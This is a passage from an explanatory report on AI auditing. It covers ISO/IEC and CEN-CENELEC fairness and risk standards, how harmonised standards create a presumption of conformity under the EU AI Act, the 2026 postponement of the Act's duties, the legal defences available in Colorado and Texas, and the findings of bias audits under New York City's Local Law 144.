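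That gap disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate, or if the model approves defaulters as readily as good borrowers. A standard that required equality on every metric would therefore rule out any useful model wherever repayment rates differ. A lender could still comply by refusing everybody. ISO/IEC gives the similar example of rejecting all candidates, which is unbiased although qualified people would find it unfair.

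Unlike TR 24027, TS 12791 sets requirements. The lender has to choose tolerances for the correctness of the model's results before it evaluates the model, and justify them in writing. The tolerances must be testable, and those for outputs must be numerical. After testing, the lender has to tell relevant stakeholders about any difference in correctness between groups and explain it. ISO/IEC gives a maximum false positive rate as an example of a limit, but does not say what the maximum should be. Neither the clause on the system's life cycle nor the one on techniques for reducing bias includes an acceptable value.

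The lender also has some discretion in interpreting "correctness", which covers a gap in error rates but may not cover a gap in approval rates. The lender in the example could set a tolerance of five points for equality of opportunity, record why it preferred that metric, and pass without ever reporting the 16-point gap in approvals.

The specification is stricter about how the lender reaches its verdict. If the lender can identify at-risk groups from its data, it must label them for testing, even if it keeps those labels out of the training data. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit-risk system trained without information on gender, whose developers collect that information separately to test for bias. The lender must also declare which stakeholders took part in its decisions, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with the system. The clause does not specify what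 happens if they are not.

### The draft European risk standard

The European draft prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". This scope addresses the Commission's main objection to ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC opened the draft to comments in May and June 2026.

The draft defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Under the scope clause, providers must "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers then identify what could go wrong, estimate each risk, reduce it where necessary, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They keep collecting information after the system is on the market.

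For example, a scoring model handles 50,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 1,000 good borrowers, or 2 per cent of the total. Two providers could each establish a criterion for this harm and reach different results. One with a limit of 3 per cent could sell the model as it stands, while one with a limit of 1 per cent would have to improve it first.

CEN-CENELEC's draft limits the provider's discretion, however, with separate parts on management's policy for setting the criteria, the process for updating them, and the evidence behind them. The provider also needs criteria for the overall risk that remains, because small risks add up. For example, if outdated addresses, misspelt names and irregular incomes each cause wrong refusals in 0.8 per cent of applications, each stays below a limit of 1 per cent, but together they could affect 2.4 per cent.

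The provider must also consider the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. If comparable models wrongly refused 0.5 per cent, a provider would need to justify a limit of 3 per cent.

Even "objective" criteria contain a value judgment, because no test can establish how many wrong refusals a society should put up with.

### Why standards bodies leave the numbers out

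ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, predates AI standards and also requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying what level is acceptable. The European drafters took their definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971.

TR 24027 gives the strongest reason for not setting a single figure, which is that the right value depends on the use. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent may be tolerable in a tool that asks a doctor to look again at a scan, but intolerable in one that cuts off welfare payments. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size or type that provide or use AI, so one figure would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

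A committee would also struggle to agree on a fixed number, and Davis and Schmidt doubt that it has the authority to choose one. The national members of CEN and CENELEC come from 34 countries, and prEN 18228 has an annex section on how the protection of fundamental rights varies. A fixed number can quickly become outdated, and companies may stop improving once they reach it.

These are good reasons not to set a single number for all AI, but weaker reasons not to set one for a particular use. Toy safety standards limit how much lead a toy may release, even though toys vary widely. A financial regulator could limit how far approval rates for creditworthy applicants may differ between groups, and a standard could specify the test. Unlike a standards committee, the regulator would answer to the public for the number.

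The main argument for using standards as audit criteria was that the audited party doesn't control them, and letting the provider choose its own tolerance partly restores that control. TS 12791 reduces this problem by requiring the lender to commit to its tolerances before the evaluation. But developers test their models constantly while building them, so the lender may already have a good idea of the result when it picks the figure. The auditor should ask for those earlier results and report the tolerance next to her verdict, so that an applicant can see that the lender chose the five-point limit it passed.

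### Document, process, measurement or result?

A reader can tell what a clause requires by looking at the verb after "shall" and asking what the organisation would have to show an auditor.

| The clause demands | Example | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document | ISO/IEC 42001: document how the organisation acquired and selected its data | The record | The lender accurately recorded a poor choice of data |
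| A process | ISO/IEC 42001: assess risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur | Dated assessments | Every assessment underestimated the risk |
| A measurement | TS 12791: compare the correctness of outputs between groups | Test results for each group | The gap is large |
| A result | ISO/IEC 42001: ensure that data meet the organisation's quality requirements | Data checked against the requirements | The requirements are too lax |

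A clause can require less than its heading suggests. The ISO/IEC 42001 control headed "AI system verification and validation" only requires an organisation to define and document its testing measures and specify criteria for using them. A lender could satisfy the wording of this control with a good test plan, although the standard's main clauses also require it to carry out the controls it has adopted and monitor whether they work.

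"Ensure" needs similar care, because a requirement that uses the word may require a process rather than a result. Under another control, the organisation must ensure that its responsible approach to AI considers customers' expectations. The auditor can check whether somebody considered them, but the organisation doesn't have to meet them.

Even a clause that demands a result constrains a company less if the company sets the required value itself. The lender writes its own data quality requirements (last row of the table) and can loosen them before the next audit, but it cannot change the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

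## How does meeting a standard come to count as obeying the law?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a lender follows that standard, but if a regulator asks whether the lender also obeys the AI Act, it has to prove that separately. Companies that follow a harmonised standard avoid much of this work because EU law gives them a presumption of conformity. EN 18286, on quality management, is the only AI standard with harmonised status so far.

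### From legal requirement to cited standard

The EU has regulated many products in this way since the 1980s. For the AI Act, the route has six steps:

1. Legislators set the essential requirements. These are in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The Commission asks the standards bodies for standards on named subjects. The European Commission lists ten for the AI Act. Eight of them correspond to essential requirements, and the other two are quality management and conformity assessment.
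3. CEN and CENELEC draft the standards, and their national members comment and vote. An annex to the standard, known as Annex ZA, shows which clauses are meant to satisfy which provisions of the Act.
4. The Commission compares the finished text with the Act.
5. If the text passes, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal.
6. The presumption of conformity takes effect and lasts as long as the citation does.

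A standard published by CEN and CENELEC therefore has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, hosted by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, explains that the Commission cites a standard only if it meets the relevant legal requirements. Even then, the presumption extends only to requirements "actually covered" by the standard, so a provider cannot use a standard on logging to prove that its data are good.

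EN 18286 went from public draft to citation in about a year. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to its members in October 2025. It adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The rules for this route may change. The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on European standardisation with a new one, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for OpenForum Europe, an organisation that works on open technology policy.

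### What the presumption shifts

According to the European Commission, meeting the standard shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity with the law. The provider still has to show that it meets the standard, because the presumption of conformity depends on this.

Suppose the Commission cites a logging standard that does not require providers to record the model version. The lender keeps every record the standard requires. A faulty update makes the model refuse several hundred good borrowers, and nobody can tell which version handled which application. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risky situations. The lender would otherwise have to convince its supervisor that its logs met this requirement, but because it followed the standard, the supervisor has to show that they did not.

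The supervisor could rebut the presumption by showing that the missing field made the faulty decisions untraceable. It would have an easier case if the lender had also failed to keep records that the standard does require, because the presumption would not cover those records.

The Act provides for cases where a standard is at fault. A national authority that restricts or withdraws a system must report why, and one of the listed reasons is a shortcoming in a harmonised standard. If the Commission agrees, it starts the procedure for objecting to the standard, which can end with a restricted citation or none. Authorities can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

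The presumption is also limited to the AI Act. A rejected applicant who sues the lender under equality law does not have to rebut it, because EN 18286 does not support any provision of equality law. In *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice similarly held that a presumption under EU construction product rules did not bind a national court deciding whether crushed stone was of merchantable quality under a contract.

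"Meets the harmonised standard" and "complies with the Act" are therefore separate audit findings. An auditor can report the first on the evidence she has gathered. She can add that the law presumes compliance with the provisions the standard covers, but she should disclose any evidence she has seen that would rebut that presumption.

### EN 18286 and its annex

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. Under CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft, the lender would first identify the legal requirements that apply and list the AI systems covered. It would then choose how to meet each essential requirement, perhaps by following another harmonised standard, and turn that choice into concrete specifications for the model. Later clauses require the lender to test the model, monitor it in use, report serious incidents and correct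 faults. If the lender finds a fault in one system, it has to consider whether its other systems have the same fault.

The draft's Annex ZA matches these clauses with the law. The table shows six of its rows, with the subject of each provision added.

| Provision of the AI Act | Clauses of the draft | Remark in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation | 8.7.1 | |
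| Article 17(1)(f): procedures for managing data | 8.5 | |
| Article 17(1)(g): risk management | 8.1 | Applies only if the provider's risk management already meets Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(i): reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | |
| Article 17(2): measures in proportion to the provider's size | Not covered | |
| Article 72: monitoring after the system is on the market | 9.4 | |

The remark on risk management removes much of the benefit a provider might hope for, because the lender can rely on clause 8.1 only if its risk management already complies with Article 9, which is harder to prove. prEN 18228, the standard meant to help with that, is still a draft. Until the Commission cites it, the lender has to argue for itself that the risks it accepts are acceptable.

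The row on data also covers only the procedures that Article 17 requires for collecting, labelling and storing data, not the requirements that Article 10 sets for the data themselves. A lender could have excellent procedures and still train its model on records with few self-employed borrowers. The draft refers providers to separate standards on data quality and bias to address that problem.

The draft also does not cover Article 17(2), which lets small providers scale down their quality management if they keep the rigour needed to comply. A lender with twelve employees would therefore get no presumption that its reduced version was rigorous enough.

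The draft's advice on consulting people whom a system may harm is in an informative annex and uses "should" throughout, so a provider could ignore it and still conform.

It is less clear how far citing EN 18286 creates a presumption for Article 17. Article 40 of the Act grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15. Of the provisions in the draft's table, only the one on technical documentation is in Section 2, so on a literal reading the presumption might not cover the quality management system, which is the main subject of EN 18286.

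Article 40(1), which creates the presumption, still names only Section 2, although two other texts give some support for a broader reading. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, required the Commission to request further standards that would give a presumption for both sections, where these overlap with other product laws. The draft's annex is also written as if a standard can cover Article 17.

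The October 2025 table has no legal force, and the final annex or the Decision could cover fewer provisions. An auditor should use the final annex and the Decision to decide which findings carry a presumption. For every other provision, she has to judge the lender against the Act itself.

EN 18286 may matter less to a bank than to other lenders. Under Article 17(4), a bank subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils most of its duty to run a quality management system by following those rules. It must still satisfy Article 17 directly on risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents.

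### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

European standards bodies may adopt an international standard unchanged, and the European Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards where they fit. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. Part of the mismatch, according to the Commission, is whose risks the standard covers.

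The two standards also define success differently. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives for AI and manages its work to meet them. Under the European draft, quality means compliance with the Act, so a provider that breaks the Act fails even if it meets all its own objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a bank choose which departments to cover, while CEN-CENELEC's draft defines the scope as a set of AI systems. Under the draft, a bank could still leave out the loan model, but then it could not use the standard to show that it met its duties for that model.

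The draft includes a table that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Planning, support and performance evaluation have counterparts there. The table lists none for the strategy for regulatory compliance, or for the chapter on suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after launch and serious incidents. The two standards overlap slightly more than the table shows, because that chapter's rules on correcting nonconformities come from ISO/IEC 42001, according to a note in the chapter.

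A lender that has the certificate can reuse many of its records, such as those on staff training and internal reviews, to help show that it meets Article 17. It cannot use the certificate itself as proof.

### Complying without a harmonised standard

Providers don't have to use harmonised standards. The draft of EN 18286 describes the standard as "one voluntary means" of meeting the Act. A provider that doesn't use a harmonised standard has to describe in detail, in its technical documentation, how it meets the Act's requirements and list any other standards it applied. If it follows only part of a harmonised standard, it also has to explain how it will meet the remaining requirements.

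For example, the lender could design its own test of whether loan officers notice wrong refusals. That test might be better evidence of effective oversight than a standard's checklist, but the lender would have to convince the authority that it is. Large companies can probably afford the lawyers and engineers to make that case. Small companies are more likely to follow the standard even where it fits badly, so a voluntary standard can become nearly compulsory in practice.

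The Act also provides for common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or neglect fundamental rights, and if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption as harmonised standards. But a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, a stricter condition than for departing from a standard.

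The standards bodies have missed their deadlines, so the Commission has at least one of the grounds it needs to use this power, but it has said it does not plan to.

### Who checks the system before it goes on sale

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment. The procedure depends on the kind of system.

| System | Example | Who assesses it |
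|---|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III of the Act, other than biometrics | Credit scoring, sorting job applications | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has applied cited standards or common specifications for Articles 8 to 15 | Emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | Emotion recognition | A notified body |
| AI in a product that EU safety law already regulates | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

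For biometric systems that police, migration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The loan model falls in the first row, so its provider, the lender, assesses it. The lender checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that the model's design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the model first, so this is a first-party audit in the auditors' terms used earlier, even though a customer might take the CE mark for someone else's approval.

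A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for further evidence or tests, run tests itself, and get access to the training data where it needs to. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits.

In biometrics, harmonised standards therefore determine whether a provider may assess itself, as well as who bears the burden of proof. A provider that applies cited standards for all of Articles 8 to 15 may choose self-assessment. If such standards are missing, or the provider applies them only in part, it must go to a notified body. Applying EN 18286 alone is not enough for self-assessment, because it does not cover most of those articles. Once the other standards are available, makers of emotion recognition software will be able to avoid an independent examination that they would need today if the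 rules already applied. Legislators evidently thought a good standard could replace the examiner, but that depends on the provider applying the standard honestly, which nobody outside the company will have checked.

The European Union's amending regulation applies the same logic to products. A toy manufacturer can assess its own toy if it has applied the harmonised toy standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If an AI component makes the toy high-risk, the manufacturer can still assess it without a notified body, but only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Articles 8 to 15.

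The amendments removed machinery from this system. The Commission will instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those cited under the AI Act.

### The delay of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products, but the standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview that its research service last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline for the standards in April 2025 and an extended one that August.

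The European Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press notice, *AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted the act on 29 June (*Voting result*, 2026). The act entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the duties would have applied.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's reasons for the change include the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but the Council of the EU's statement on the adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a fixed timeline, so the duties will apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready.

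By October 2026, only EN 18286 had completed the process, and the European Parliament's research service described the rest as still under development. The table follows the plan in the draft of EN 18286, updated with later drafts.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft out for comment from May 2026 |
| Article 10: data, including bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In development |
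| Article 12: logs | prEN 18229-1 | Draft available in July 2026 |
| Article 15: accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Article 15: cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft available in July 2026 |
| Article 17: quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |

The table omits Articles 13 and 14, on information for deployers and human oversight, because it is unclear which standard covers them. In the 2025 plan they belonged to prEN 18229-1, then titled "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the title of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) mentions only logging. The subject of the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), has not changed.

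If prEN 18228 takes as long to go from draft to citation as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it around May 2027. Providers would then have about half a year to adapt before the duties for credit scoring begin. This timeline is probably optimistic, because the risk standard has to address what counts as acceptable harm, which is more contentious than how a company organises its records.

The Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that launches its model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting Articles 8 to 15 until it changes the design significantly. The amending regulation does not settle whether routine monthly retraining on new loans counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must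 comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

An auditor who examines the lender before December 2027 can use the Act's requirements as criteria if the lender agrees. If the lender fails to meet one, she should report that the lender is not ready for the Act, since it has not yet broken the law.

### Defences in Colorado and Texas

In two US states, by contrast, following a recognised framework can protect a company after it has broken the law. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, set two conditions for this defence. The company had to find the violation itself, through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and correct it. Apart from the violation, it also had to comply with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a framework substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the law's own requirements.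 The company had to prove all this to the state attorney general.

In 2025, Colorado postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 while legislators argued over how to rewrite it. The 2024 text shows how such a defence can work, but companies may no longer be able to rely on it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including red-team testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. An internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

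Suppose a lender discovers that its model refuses too many applicants from one group, and corrects it. Under Colorado's 2024 text, the lender would have had a defence if it followed the frameworks named in the law, but not if the attorney general had found the problem first. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, regardless of who finds the problem. But if an authority proves that the model breaches the Act, meeting the standard does not excuse the breach, though it may count in the lender's favour when the authority sets a fine.

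Unlike the European presumption, the American approach gives companies a reason to look for their own violations. Its weakness is the choice of criteria. Colorado's legislators named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and a company could satisfy both while setting its own lenient tolerances. Texas requires only substantial compliance, so a court would also have to decide how much of a framework a company may ignore.

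Both states' texts refer to the newest version of the NIST document they name. When NIST revises that document, the condition for the defence changes without a vote in either legislature, even if the new version is weaker. The EU cites a particular edition, EN 18286:2026, and a revised edition would need its own review and citation before replacing it.

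## What have legally required audits found?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so evidence about compulsory audits has to come from other laws. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires bias audits of hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The New York law prescribes the formula for auditors to use but sets no result that a tool has to reach. The DSA sets broad duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights, and auditors have to work out how to test whether platforms meet them.

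### Who needs an audit in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains its scope in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers jobs based at least part time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office. The vendor that built the tool does not have to have it audited, but may arrange an audit that its customers can use.

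The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this happens when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. At one, the score counts for 60 per cent of the decision to interview, so the company needs an audit. At the other, the score counts for 40 per cent and a written test for 60 per cent, so the company does not need one, even if the program is equally biased at both. Each company decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights.

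### Selections, scores and the missing pass mark

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people in the group who move forward divided by the number who applied. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

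The city's rule illustrates the calculation with a tool that screened the CVs of 2,571 people. The ratio was 0.979 for women and 0.85 for Native Americans of both sexes. But the tool selected only 7 of the 17 Native American women, or 41.2 per cent, against 52.2 per cent of white men, which gives these women a ratio of 0.789, the lowest in the example. An audit that compared people only by sex and only by race would have missed this disparity.

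If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. Ratios based on such small numbers are unreliable, so the auditor may omit the ratio for any category with less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as she justifies the omission and reports the category's size and rate. She could therefore leave out the lowest ratio in the city's own example. The exception makes statistical sense for a single audit, but it may leave the smallest groups without a ratio however many audits employers publish.

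The scoring rate can also miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 70 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is 6 per cent and men's is 14 per cent, a ratio of 0.43. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, count this mismatch between the required metrics and how employers actually use the tools among the law's main flaws.

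Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act on the ratio, whatever it is, so an employer can publish a very poor result and still comply. The law also sets no pass mark. If an employer says that its tool "passed" the New York audit, either the auditor or the employer chose the mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection points out that other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and it sends discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

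### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

Many readers apply their own pass mark of 0.8, taken from federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one doesn't protect the employer from every claim.

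The ratio measures the size of a gap but not how easily chance could have produced it. For that, statisticians divide the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance if the tool treated both groups alike:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 5 per cent of the time.

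| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | *z* | Further people selected from B at A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 (50%) | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 0.75 | 2.4 | 15 |
| 20 of 40 (50%) | 9 of 24 (37.5%) | 0.75 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 2,250 of 5,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 5.8 | 250 |

In the first row, the overall selection rate is 245 out of 520, or 47.1 per cent, which gives a standard error of 0.052. The gap of 0.125 is 2.4 standard errors, so the employer fails on both measures. The small employer in the second row has the same ratio, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about a third of the time. The large employer in the third row comfortably satisfies the four-fifths rule, but its gap would almost never arise by chance. That gap also deprives far more people of an interview than the other two combined.

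The four-fifths rule therefore flags small employers too readily and large ones too rarely. A significance test has the opposite bias, since with enough applicants it will flag a difference too small to matter. If an auditor reports the ratio, *z* and the numbers of applicants, readers can see which problem applies. The city does not require statistical significance, although it lets auditors use artificial test data when real data are too scarce for a "statistically significant" audit.

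The choice of comparison group is also a problem. Each group is compared with the one that has the highest rate, and with fourteen combinations of sex and race, luck partly determines which one that is. In the city's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The 16 Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest rate, 75 per cent, and the auditor has to compare every other combination with it. Even a fair tool would produce some low ratios in a sample this small.

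### Fourteen criteria from one short rule

Lam and colleagues, who developed the criterion audit, derived 14 criteria for Local Law 144 from its text and their own work as auditors. The table paraphrases them and compares each with the city's rule and guidance.

| Subject | Criterion | Basis in the city's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Define the tool | Implied |
| Impact | Define and describe the dataset | Required in the published summary |
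| Impact | Define the demographic categories that the data can cover | Categories set by the rule |
| Impact | Define good and bad outcomes for candidates, if the tool selects | Implied by the selection rate |
| Impact | Define a metric that corresponds to the selection or scoring rate | Required |
| Impact | Identify favoured and disfavoured groups | Implied by the impact ratio |
| Impact | Disclose the ratios for all disfavoured groups | Required, except for the smallest groups |
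| Impact | Calculate statistical significance, if the tool selects | None |
| Governance | Make somebody accountable for the risk of disparate impact | None |
| Governance | Define that party's duties clearly | None |
| Governance | Show that the party has carried them out | None |
| Risk | Complete a risk assessment | None |
| Risk | Identify the relevant risks of bias | None |
| Risk | Evaluate those risks appropriately | None |

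By this comparison, half of the criteria go beyond the law: the test of significance and all six on governance and risk. The extra criteria can still help an auditor choose the right calculation. Lam and colleagues describe a tool that shows recruiters its results in pages. Candidates on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter, so an auditor who counted everyone the tool listed as "selected" would miss the decision that mattered, which was whom to put on the first page. A risk assessment could alert the auditor to this.

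Auditors may need to use judgment even when applying a required criterion. For example, an auditor could base the selection rate on interviews or on job offers and get different ratios for the same tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, concludes that the city largely left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

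### Few employers publish an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the documents the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

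| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The 95 per cent of employers without a published audit report did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit it has not published. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

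The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leaves out much of the market for low-paid work. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But a job seeker who has to find a report before deciding whether to apply would face the same difficulties as the students, who had an hour's training.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish a bad result. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more than the fine. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer withdrew a published report with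 ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the researchers could not establish why.

### What the published audits contain

The 18 reports that Wright and colleagues found included duplicates. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, later collected 44 reports published up to November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each of a particular tool and position, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

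The finding that nearly all ratios pass and the finding that most audits have a failing ratio can describe much the same data. The 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 per cent of ratios (nine in 386) fall below 0.8, and these are scattered at random, about half of all reports will contain at least one failing ratio.

In the larger collection, all the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the gap was between a group of non-white applicants and a more successful group of white applicants. The others showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if small samples caused some of the low ratios.

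Missing data make even the high ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose race or sex the auditor did not know. The rule excludes these people from the calculation and requires the employer to publish their number. Gerchick and colleagues used that number to calculate how far a ratio could be wrong. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are missing from the data, then the group's true selection rate lies between

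*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lower limit applies if all the missing people belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all.

In the city's CV example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, and 250 people were missing from the data. The reported ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.84. If all 250 missing people were Black and the white rate stayed the same, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if the tool selected none of them, to 1.27, if it selected them all. The ratio for women, a much larger group, could not fall below 0.8 even under the worst assumption.

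Across the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70 per cent of ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to have all belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Many of the audits therefore cannot rule out that the tools are worse than reported, although the missing data do not show that they are.

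Other problems affected the calculation itself:

- **Ratios above 1.** More than half of the audits contained at least one, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.
- **Artificial data.** Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in one case the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Such results reveal little or nothing about how the tool treats real applicants.
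- **Pooled data.** The rule lets employers rely on combined data from several users of the same tool, provided that they contribute their own. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on the same analyses. A reader often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

Tracking a tool over time was also difficult. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers cannot tell whether a better ratio reflects a fairer tool, a different tool or different applicants.

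### How auditors experienced the law

Interviews with the auditors help explain these problems. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the law's aim but did not think it was an effective way to audit hiring tools. They objected most to its definition of a tool, which vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow.

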